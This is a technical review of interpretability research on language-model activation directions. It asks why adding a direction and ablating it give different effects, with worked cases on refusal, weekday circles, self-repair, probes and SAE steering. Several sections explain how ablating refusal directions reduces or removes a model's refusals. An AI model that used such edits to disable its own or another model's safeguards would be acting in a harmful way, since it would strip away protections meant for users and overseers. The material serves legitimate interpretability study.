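The result of an addition test also depends on where in the computation the test is done. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects both words there. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its output already combines the two words. A late representation can therefore look sufficient while the earlier ones that feed it look only necessary. Qwen needed Quirke's first-layer head for clock times, but the head didn't carry addition into a subtraction prompt. It may be an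 early part of this kind.

### One sum with different thresholds

AND and OR can be the same circuit with different thresholds. Suppose a behaviour occurs when the sum of three signals exceeds a threshold T, and each signal is 1 on inputs with the behaviour and 0 on inputs without it.

| T | Removing one signal from (1, 1, 1) | Adding one signal to (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Behaviour continues | Behaviour starts |
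| 1.5 | Behaviour continues | Behaviour does not start |
| 2.5 | Behaviour stops | Behaviour does not start |

With the middle threshold, removing any one signal doesn't break the behaviour and adding any one doesn't produce it, even though the behaviour depends only on these signals. Failing both tests is therefore weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant.

More generally, suppose the signals add up to S on inputs with the behaviour and to zero on inputs without it, and one direction carries s of that total. Removing the direction stops the behaviour if S − s ≤ T, and adding it starts the behaviour if s > T. In this model, a direction can pass both tests at its natural value only if s is more than half of S. Other directions may carry the rest, so Arditi and colleagues' refusal result is compatible with further refusal directions.

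Whether a direction looks necessary can also depend on the dataset, even when the model is unchanged. If every prompt in a dataset supplies one extra unit of signal from another source, a circuit with a threshold of 2.5 behaves as if its threshold were 1.5, so removing the direction might no longer break the behaviour.

### Several directions for refusal

The search for further refusal directions has turned up a great many. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N so that every combination

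r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

would both reduce refusal when ablated and cause it when added. Such a region is called a concept cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. As with Arditi and colleagues' directions, success in both tests was part of the search, so the cones don't show how often the tests agree.

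A five-dimensional cone does not imply five separate mechanisms either. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the projection on the other unchanged at the point of the edit. But when Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the projection on a second, perpendicular one also shrank in later layers, so those layers evidently compute part of one signal from the other.

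They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to meet this condition approximately. Each still affected refusal, although those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together increased the effect, with diminishing returns. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase it, presumably because they were copies of one signal.

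This pattern fits a sum better than a pure OR or AND gate. With an OR gate, removing one representation would have no effect, and with an AND gate, removing a second would add nothing to removing the first. If the model refuses when the sum of several representations passes a threshold, removing one stops the refusals that were closest to the threshold, and removing more stops the rest.

### Many directions or one shared signal?

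Easy addition and weak removal can also occur together when there is only one signal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including responses to harmful requests, to questions too vague to answer, and to requests that assumed the model had a body. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were clearly different but still related.

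Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse. On a test set where the unedited model refused exactly half the prompts, each direction raised refusal in Gemma 2 9B to at least 92 per cent, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had little effect in Llama 3 8B and none in Qwen 7B. Ablating a single direction usually left most refusals in place, most clearly in Gemma. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed refusals far more broadly.

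Eleven directions that each start refusal but rarely stop it look like an OR circuit. The success of the mixed direction points to a simpler explanation, since it is itself a single direction. Suppose refusal depends on one shared direction c, and each measured direction is an equal blend of c and something specific to its own category:

rᵢ = 0.71c + 0.71sᵢ,

where c and all the sᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. Any two of the rᵢ then have a cosine of about 0.5, as in the data. Adding α units of any rᵢ raises the projection on c by 0.71α, and a larger α makes up for the imperfect aim. But ablating rᵢ on a request from a different category removes only half of that request's projection on c, and there is no way to ablate more strongly. Averaging the 11 directions makes the category-specific parts small, and ablating the average leaves at most about 8 per cent.

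In this example, an inaccurate direction makes addition succeed and removal fail, even though the model has no redundancy. Joad and colleagues also found evidence for a shared component. A small core of SAE features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many other features were specific to one or a few kinds. Adding different directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. For example, directions from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was an AI. Still, the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are hard to explain as copies of one signal, so the two studies together seem to fit best with a large shared component and some weaker separate ones.

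### Refusal that five directions did not control

For other kinds of refusal, even several directions may not be enough. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary refusals of harmful requests with refusals made because the prompt tells the model to decline everything, even a question about how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

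Both edits extend naturally from one direction to k directions v₁, …, v_k. Addition becomes

h' = h + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k,

and ablation becomes h' = h − Ph, where P projects onto the space that the k directions span. Wang and colleagues call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if the effect of each edit grows as directions are added up to t, then levels off. An edited answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

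In tests of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, one direction controlled ordinary safety refusal nearly as well as five did, under both addition and ablation. Several ways of computing that direction worked. In Llama, averaging and singular value decomposition (SVD) gave effective control, but principal component analysis was less reliable. This may be because principal component analysis subtracts the average difference between the two groups before it looks for directions, and that average may be the most useful part.

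Five directions did not reliably control instructed refusal. In Llama, the benefit of adding directions levelled off after about three, while ablating even five had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also damaged the text. Ablating the directions for safety refusal had little effect on instructed refusal in either model, so similar-looking refusals can have different internal causes.

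With only two fairly small models tested, the result is best read as a failure of these five directions. It doesn't show that instructed refusal occupies more than five dimensions. The directions came from the last token of completed responses, so they may represent a refusal already written more than the decision to refuse. The instruction also stayed in the prompt, and ablation covered only the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have attended to it again. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength for addition but used a default range of layers for ablation. Any of these problems could have made the five directions fail, even if one better direction, or an edit at more places, would succeed.

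### Days of the week

Some concepts need more than one dimension for a clearer reason. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Their main example is the circle on which several models place the days of the week. Numbering Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, day k sits at

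(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Projecting out the plane of the circle puts all seven days at the same point, which removes the plane's information about the day. Removing only the second coordinate keeps Monday distinct but merges Tuesday with Sunday, because both have a first coordinate of 0.62. The other four days also merge in pairs.

No single added vector can move every day forward by one, because that operation is a rotation by 51 degrees, which shifts each point in a different direction. The vector from Monday (1, 0) to Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives about (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday forward moves Friday back. The difference-in-means method gives a zero vector for "one day later", because moving every day forward produces the same seven points with the same average. An added vector can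 force the model towards one particular day, but that is a different task from moving each day forward.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They replaced the day's point on the circle with another day's point. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average across the questions, because other parts of the activation might also encode the original day and interfere. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire activation did. The experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer when nothing else in the activation contradicts it, but not that changing the circle alone would override the original day.

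In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) accounted for the geometry by adding c_t − c_s, the difference between the two days' average activations, to change day s into day t. Each starting day therefore received its own vector. They then tested whether the points between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

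When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. An addition that is somewhat too short can therefore have almost no effect, even if it follows the right path. Removing the representation by zeroing or averaging the plane collapses the ring to a single point. Activations were only 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre for prompts evenly divided between two days than for prompts that indicated one day. Moving an activation all the way to the centre may therefore disrupt the model as well as hide the day.

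### Redundancy and self-repair

In the OR circuit, b does the same thing whether or not a is present. In self-repair, a later part changes its output after the removal and makes up for some of the loss. Either way, the drop in behaviour understates what the removed part was doing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score. Later MLP layers, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. For layers in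 the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for individual attention heads across ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the prediction improved after the head was removed.

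Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup part. Just before the output, this step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a useful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. If the correct token's score is 15 and the divisor falls by about 2 per cent, this adds back roughly 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

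The best-known backups are those GPT-2-small uses in the recipient-name task, where three attention heads normally copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight documented backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

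Gong and colleagues prove that a backup that is fully inactive in the unedited model can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as a part that does nothing. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

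### Backup or counterweight?

Whether self-repair makes removal and addition disagree depends on how it works. Suppose a representation adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron always cancels 70% of whatever the representation adds. Removing the representation lowers the score by only 0.3, and adding it to another input raises the score by only 0.3, so the two tests agree. Now suppose instead that the later part does nothing while the representation is present, but adds 0.7 when the representation is removed from an input that calls for the behaviour. Removal still lowers the score by only 0.3, but adding the representation to an input without the behaviour can raise the score by the full 1, so the tests disagree.

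Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup is usually a counterweight. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict's score. The researchers varied the true-or-false signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the natural value, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later direction r contributed to the verdict. If r were a backup that switched on, its contribution should stay flat until λ fell below some level and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line,

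E(λ) = own + γλ,

where own is the contribution at λ = 0 and γ is the slope.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that those directions opposed the core. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses fairly well. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

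A later head can also look like a dormant backup when its output simply falls in a straight line as the core's rises. Suppose the core adds λ to the score and the head adds 0.7 − 0.7λ. At the natural dose, λ = 1, the head adds nothing, so ablating it alone leaves the score unchanged. Ablating the core alone lowers the score by 0.3, but ablating both lowers it by 1. The joint damage far exceeds the sum of the separate damages, even though the head has not switched on in response to the core's removal. Gong and colleagues' comparison can therefore identify a part that matters after another is removed, but several doses must be tested to tell a backup from a counterweight.

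The counterweight account also fits the behaviour of unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution, as a counterweight would.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is strong for their task, but they chose the later directions because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so not all self-repair may work this way. If most of it does, self-repair is a poor explanation for cases where adding a direction produces a behaviour but removing it doesn't stop that behaviour, including the direction for declining to answer in Llama. Redundant signals, or a response that levels off, would be more likely causes.

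### Telling a joint requirement from an incomplete direction

If adding a representation has only a weak effect, the behaviour may need a second representation, or the researcher may have found only part of the first. Suppose that a direction captures 60 per cent of the only signal that matters, and that the score rises in proportion to the signal. Removing the direction and adding it, both at natural values, will then each produce 60 per cent of the natural difference in score. Incompleteness alone therefore weakens both results equally, so clearly unequal results suggest that the direction's effect depends on the rest of the input.

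A test with four conditions measures this dependence. Let y₁₁ be the score with both parts present, y₁₀ and y₀₁ the scores with only one present, and y₀₀ the score with neither. The interaction is

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀.

It is 0.5 for the AND circuit above, −1 for the OR circuit, and zero if the parts' effects add. If we treat everything else about the question as the second part, it is +14 questions in Gemma and −148 in Llama for the abstention directions.

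A positive interaction doesn't establish that there are two representations. A single signal that must pass a threshold also looks like an AND circuit when it is split into two arbitrary pieces, because neither piece is enough alone. Natural inputs on which the supposed parts, a and b, vary separately are more informative. If adding a produces the behaviour when only b is present, but not when both are absent, that supports a joint requirement. If the missing piece always rises and falls with the direction already found, no such inputs exist, and there is little reason to call it a second representation.

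Replacing the whole activation at the same layer and token helps locate what is missing. If the replacement doesn't produce the behaviour, the model needs something from another token or layer, and no better direction at this site will be enough. If it does, researchers can compare the best single direction with the best pair on new inputs. A better single direction that matches the whole activation would show that the original was incomplete. If even the best single direction falls short and a pair succeeds, the behaviour uses at least two dimensions at that site, though they may belong to one feature, as in the weekday circle. This comparison needs natural values, because a direction trained only for its effect can mix in other things that change the score.

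Adding a representation at greater strength does not reliably show whether the behaviour also needs a second one. A direction that captures 60 per cent of a signal should produce the full effect at about 1.7 times its natural strength. But the AND circuit above also responds when a is doubled, even though b is absent, so success at a higher strength does not rule out a missing representation. The test points clearly to one only when no strength works, as in the circuit that multiplies a and b, and even then the added vector may have damaged the model before it could take effect.

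## Why can a direction reveal a concept without controlling the behaviour?

A linear probe can detect a concept perfectly from a direction that has no influence on the behaviour. The probe uses only the projection h·u, which earlier layers produce. For a small edit, adding the direction measures only the slope g·u, which depends on later layers, while ablating it measures the product (h·u)(g·u).

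If the projection onto a direction tracks the concept but the behaviour's slope along that direction is zero, the direction detects the concept, but neither adding nor ablating it changes the behaviour. If the slope is large but ordinary activations have almost no component along the direction, adding it produces the behaviour, while ablating it does nothing because there is almost nothing to remove.

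### Three directions for one concept

The activations determine the mean difference r and the probe direction w. The gradient g shows what later layers respond to, so it depends on their weights and on the input.

r and w point the same way if, within each class, variation along r is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction. If there is such a correlation, the probe tilts away from r to cancel noise. Nothing comparable ties g to r or w.

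In the earlier two-coordinate example, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, so r points along (1, 0) and w along (1, −1). The table shows how much the score changes when we add one unit of r or one unit of w, for five possible gradients.

| g | What the score measures | Adding one unit along r | Adding one unit along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | s | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | s + n | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | s + 2n | 1 | 0 |
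| (1, 2) | s + 3n | 1 | −0.71 |
| (0, 1) | n | 0 | −0.71 |

In each of the first four rows, changing s from −1 to 1 raises the score by 2, so the concept matters equally. The probe reads s without error in every row. Yet adding the probe direction can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the last row, the score doesn't depend on the concept, but adding the probe direction still changes it.

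Adding the mean difference r works better because it reproduces the concept's average natural effect, however the activations vary within each class. If the score is linear in the activations, adding r changes it by g·r, which is exactly the difference between the average scores with and without the concept. That difference includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups, and the argument fails if the score is far from linear.

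### From the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured detection and steering along a whole family of directions between w and r:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹r, rescaled to length one.

Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, λI dominates Σ_W and the direction is r. As λ shrinks, the correlations in Σ_W have more influence and the direction moves towards the probe. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per dimension within a class.

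The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A stronger push along any direction has larger effects overall, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) At r, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest much closer to r, between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was either the same as the best probe or closer to r in 59 of 60 cases.

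How well the probe steered the model compared with r depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as r did. For sentiment, it did about as well as r, and a direction between the two beat r by 27 to 56 per cent. Much of that gain seems to come from fitting the directions on different texts from those used for steering. When the texts matched, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, though the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

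Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern by assuming that the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along r. The directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with r, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along r. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the assumption predicts that these directions have 33 to 38 per cent of r's effect. The measured values were 21, 25 and 64 per cent. The assumption also predicted where steering would peak in all six cases, so for these concepts g seems more similar to r than to w.

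A probe and an added vector are different kinds of object, so they must be converted differently when a concept is moved from one model to another. Suppose a second model stores the same information but doubles the second entry of every activation. An added vector (0, 1) must become (0, 2) to have the same effect, but a probe (0, 1) must become (0, 0.5) to give the same reading. When each was converted by the correct rule, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance in another model, and mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect. Imperfect maps between the models may account for some of the loss.

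The study ablated none of these directions, so it can't be used to compare removal with addition. It also computed its probes from a formula, and a probe trained in the usual way on few examples may point in a different direction.

### Accurate probes that disagree

Different ways of fitting a probe can give nearly perpendicular directions that all detect the same thing. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to answer in JSON (a structured data format) and another to answer in plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the developer only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers tried to predict from its activations whose instruction it would follow.

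The mean difference was 81 per cent accurate, a logistic regression probe 92 per cent and a covariance-adjusted probe 97 per cent, each at its best layer. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of wording scored 80 per cent, so the mean difference's score is little evidence that it captured anything else. The average cosine between the two better probes was about 0.3, and the mean difference was almost perpendicular to both.

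The steering tests used four of the 41 conflicts. On these, the unedited model obeyed the developer in 13.2 per cent of coherent answers. The covariance-adjusted probe separated the outcomes best, but steering with its direction raised that rate to only 15.6 per cent and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised the rate to 53.0 per cent. At a strength where this average reached 39.5 per cent, the four directions individually reached only 11 to 26 per cent.

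A probe fitted to one conflict can use anything that predicts which instruction wins, including details specific to that conflict. Averaging the four probes keeps what they have in common and shrinks the rest, much as averaging the 11 refusal directions did. The experiment covers one model, and the average direction had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of conflicting instructions. The researchers didn't steer with the plain mean difference, so the experiment doesn't show whether the average of probes would steer the model better.

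### A model that detects invented countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe told the two apart with an AUC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented entities.

They tried several directions, some from activations and some from output vectors. A token's output vector is the direction that raises the model's score for that token.

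| Direction | How well it detects invented entities | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on invented minus real entities | AUC 1.000 | Fewer refusals, more made-up answers |
| SAE feature for unfamiliar names | Active on 88 per cent of invented entities and no real ones | No change in refusals, even at 50 times |
| Output vectors of cautious openings ("Unfortunately") minus confident ones ("The") | AUC about 1 | Made-up answers fall from about 70 to 40 per cent |
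| Output vectors of refusal openings ("cannot") minus compliant ones ("Yes") | AUC about 0.7 | Refusals rise from 60 to 80 per cent on 20 easy questions (using only the part perpendicular to the cautious-opening direction) |

The oddest of these results is that adding the mean difference reduced refusals. The unedited model refuses invented entities more often than real ones, so adding the mean difference should have increased refusals if they depended linearly on the representation at a single site. The response may have been nonlinear at the strength used, or the natural refusals may depend on information at other tokens, such as those in the entity's name.

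Galeone and colleagues suggest that copying overwhelms the detection signal. They read a next-token prediction directly from the activation at layer 25, and it gave about 99 per cent probability to "Nor", the first fragment of "Norlandia". Removing the detection component hardly changed that prediction. But copying was even stronger for real entities, so copying alone can't explain why the model fails on invented ones.

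For comparison, they studied whether the same model wraps JSON in code fences, the punctuation that marks a block of code. It always did so by default. They subtracted the output vector for a fence from the one for an opening brace, and the resulting direction both detected the model's choice and controlled it. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from every answer, and none of 100 random directions did so. This is not very surprising, because the edit raises the score of one possible next token over another just before the model chooses. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search for a refusal direction to avoid edits of this kind.

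### Why the angle doesn't predict steering

The angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one does not reliably predict whether steering will work. Galeone and colleagues measured the cosine between the cautious-opening direction and the refusal direction in four models, and found values from 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees) to 0.20. The models behaved very differently despite these similar values. Gemma usually made up an answer, a small Qwen model refused 40 per cent of the time and a small Llama model always refused.

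The cosine of 0.12 may mostly reflect the researchers' choice of words. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but they have opposite effects on "It". If the output vectors were equally long and perpendicular, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real output vectors are neither, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the similar values across models are only weak evidence of a shared link between detection and refusal.

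The contrast with code fences also disappears when both cases are measured the same way. The code-fence case looked perfectly aligned only because one vector served as both detector and controller. With a detector fitted to activations, the cosine between detector and controlling direction was near the chance level of 0.02 for each behaviour. Galeone and colleagues therefore reject the angle as a predictor. The two-coordinate example shows why it can fail, since the angle between r and w is always 45 degrees but the effect of adding w ranges from 1.41 to −0.71, depending on g.

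They also tried rotating the cautious-opening direction d by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

d_rot = cos(15°)d + sin(15°)d_⊥ = 0.97d + 0.26d_⊥,

where d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to d, rescaled to length one. On new questions, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible invented facts. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

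Steering helped, but rotating the direction may not have added anything. In the preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model refused between 80 and 90 per cent of the time at every angle, including 85 per cent with no rotation. The larger test compared the rotated direction only with the unedited model. The rotated direction raised refusals by 40 percentage points on the 60 invented cases, while the unrotated direction had cut made-up answers by about 30 points on a different set.

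Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a similar concept, whether a model can answer a factual question. Among questions their three models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along the mean difference raised the share declined by 18 to 44 percentage points. The probe direction did about as well in two of the three models. The labels may explain the difference from the Norlandia result. The model already declined most questions in the "unknown" group, so the direction could partly represent declining, whereas Galeone and colleagues' labels recorded only whether the entity existed.

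### SAE features for input and output

Researchers usually name an SAE feature based on the texts that activate it, which are evidence of what it detects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately for what they respond to and what they make the model write. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most strongly when multiplied by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

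In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and almost no output score. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and almost no input score, and those in the layers between had low scores on both measures. Few features scored high on both.

A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

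The "primary" feature influenced the model, since "school" is a sensible word to predict after "primary", but it didn't make the model write about the concept in its label. A representation of an input word can affect what comes next without making the model produce that word. Removing such a feature could therefore damage predictions that depend on it, although Arad and colleagues didn't test removal.

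Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. On a standard test that rates relevance, fluency and how well the text follows the prompt, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 for features at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold over the paper's own unfiltered results. The paper reports a two- to threefold gain because it compares its filtered features with lower scores from an earlier study.

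The pattern is similar when we compare whole autoencoders. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it, which again measures detection. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a random pair steered better about 65 per cent of the time.

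Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.22. That overlaps the interval before selection, 0.16 to 0.42, so the fall is somewhat uncertain. The correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the most interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

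Methods that start from the output have an advantage in making a model mention something. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared probes and SAEs with "lens" methods, which translate activations into scores for output tokens. The lens methods generally worked best for simple topics. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned accidental correlations and that many SAE features were mislabelled. All the methods could make the text less coherent, and asking the model for the topic worked better.

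### Directions that steer but do not silence

In a small study posted on an online forum, an independent researcher tested detection, steering and "silencing" (ablation at every token), using both mean differences and logistic regression probes. Subtracting larger multiples of a direction steadily reduced the behaviour in every case, but ablation often failed.

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the probe direction |
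|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced it |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed in three of four versions of the model |

The mean difference in Mistral was also no better than guessing at detection (AUC 0.49), so it isn't an example of a direction that detects a behaviour well without silencing it. In both Gemma and the sycophancy test, however, one direction silenced the behaviour, while another detected and steered it but did not silence it.

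According to the study, a mean difference can mix the direction the model uses with a confound, such as length or formality, that also differs between the groups. For example, suppose c is the direction that matters, k is a perpendicular confound, and the mean-difference direction is u = 0.3c + 0.95k. If an activation h has a projection of 5 on c and −5 on k, subtracting 20u lowers the projection on c from 5 to −1, so strong steering works even though u points mostly along k. But h·u is 1.5 − 4.75 = −3.25, so ablation adds 3.25u and raises the projection on c to about 6. The behaviour may then become slightly stronger, as it did in Gemma.

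To test this, the researcher found the direction along which activations varied most within each class, removed it and recomputed the mean difference. In Gemma, ablating the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points, whereas ablating the original had raised it by 3. The cosine between the two directions was 0.54 in Gemma and at least 0.92 in Llama 3, where the original direction already worked. The researcher proposes using the corrected direction when the cosine is below 0.80.

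That rule correctly sorted all 22 cases in the study, but the researcher chose the threshold using those same cases, which cover only two behaviours and a few models. Self-repair could also make an ablation fail even when the model uses the direction. The confound account seems plausible for Gemma, but the sycophancy result needs a different explanation because the mean difference worked in that case and the probe failed. Ablating a probe direction can leave the concept readable elsewhere, as it does in the two-coordinate example.

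### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers perfectly need not be the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For a small edit, adding αv changes the scores of all possible next tokens by αJv, where J is a matrix with one gradient for each token. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then

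J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

A nonzero v₀ with exactly zero effect on every next-token score may not exist, because J has roughly 50,000 rows and only 4,000 columns. Even if one exists for a single prompt, it may not work for another, because J changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have very small effects, which would make vectors hard to tell apart but not strictly equivalent. The argument is much stronger for a single score, such as the log-odds of refusing. In a 4,000-dimensional space, 3,999 independent directions are perpendicular to g and so have no first-order effect on that score for a given prompt.

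Their experiments add little support. They steered two models towards formality, politeness and humour, then mixed a random perpendicular vector into each steering vector while keeping its length about the same. The text scored almost the same on measures based mainly on word lists. But text steered with the random vectors alone scored 96 to 101 per cent as high as text steered with the original vectors. Most likely, the scores barely reflected the steering, since otherwise almost any vector would make a model formal, polite and funny.

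The mathematical point doesn't depend on the experiments, but it applies only to addition. In the two-coordinate example with g = (1, 1), adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) raises the score by exactly 1. If we instead ablate each vector's direction from the activation (1, 0), where the concept is present and the noise is zero, the score falls by 1, 0 and 0.23 respectively, because the effect of ablation also depends on how far the activation extends along each direction.

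## What stops an added vector from taking effect?

Addition requires the researcher to make more choices than ablation does. She has to choose a strength as well as a layer, a set of tokens and the activations from which to compute the vector. Repeated additions also accumulate, so adding v at each of 32 layers adds about 32v in total. A direction that the model uses can therefore fail the addition test because of a poor choice.

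### Pushes too small to matter

The effect of a small added vector may fade before it reaches the output. In preliminary experiments posted on an online forum, researchers rotated activations in an early layer of three models by increasingly large angles and measured how much the activations near the end of the network changed. These later activations hardly changed at first, but began to change quickly once the rotation passed a certain angle.

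Difference-in-means directions, such as the one from English to Mandarin text, had an effect when activations were rotated by much smaller angles than random directions needed. Most SAE features needed angles about as large as random directions did. In Qwen 3 1.7B, rotating activations by about 20 degrees produced the most Mandarin, about 80 per cent of the output.

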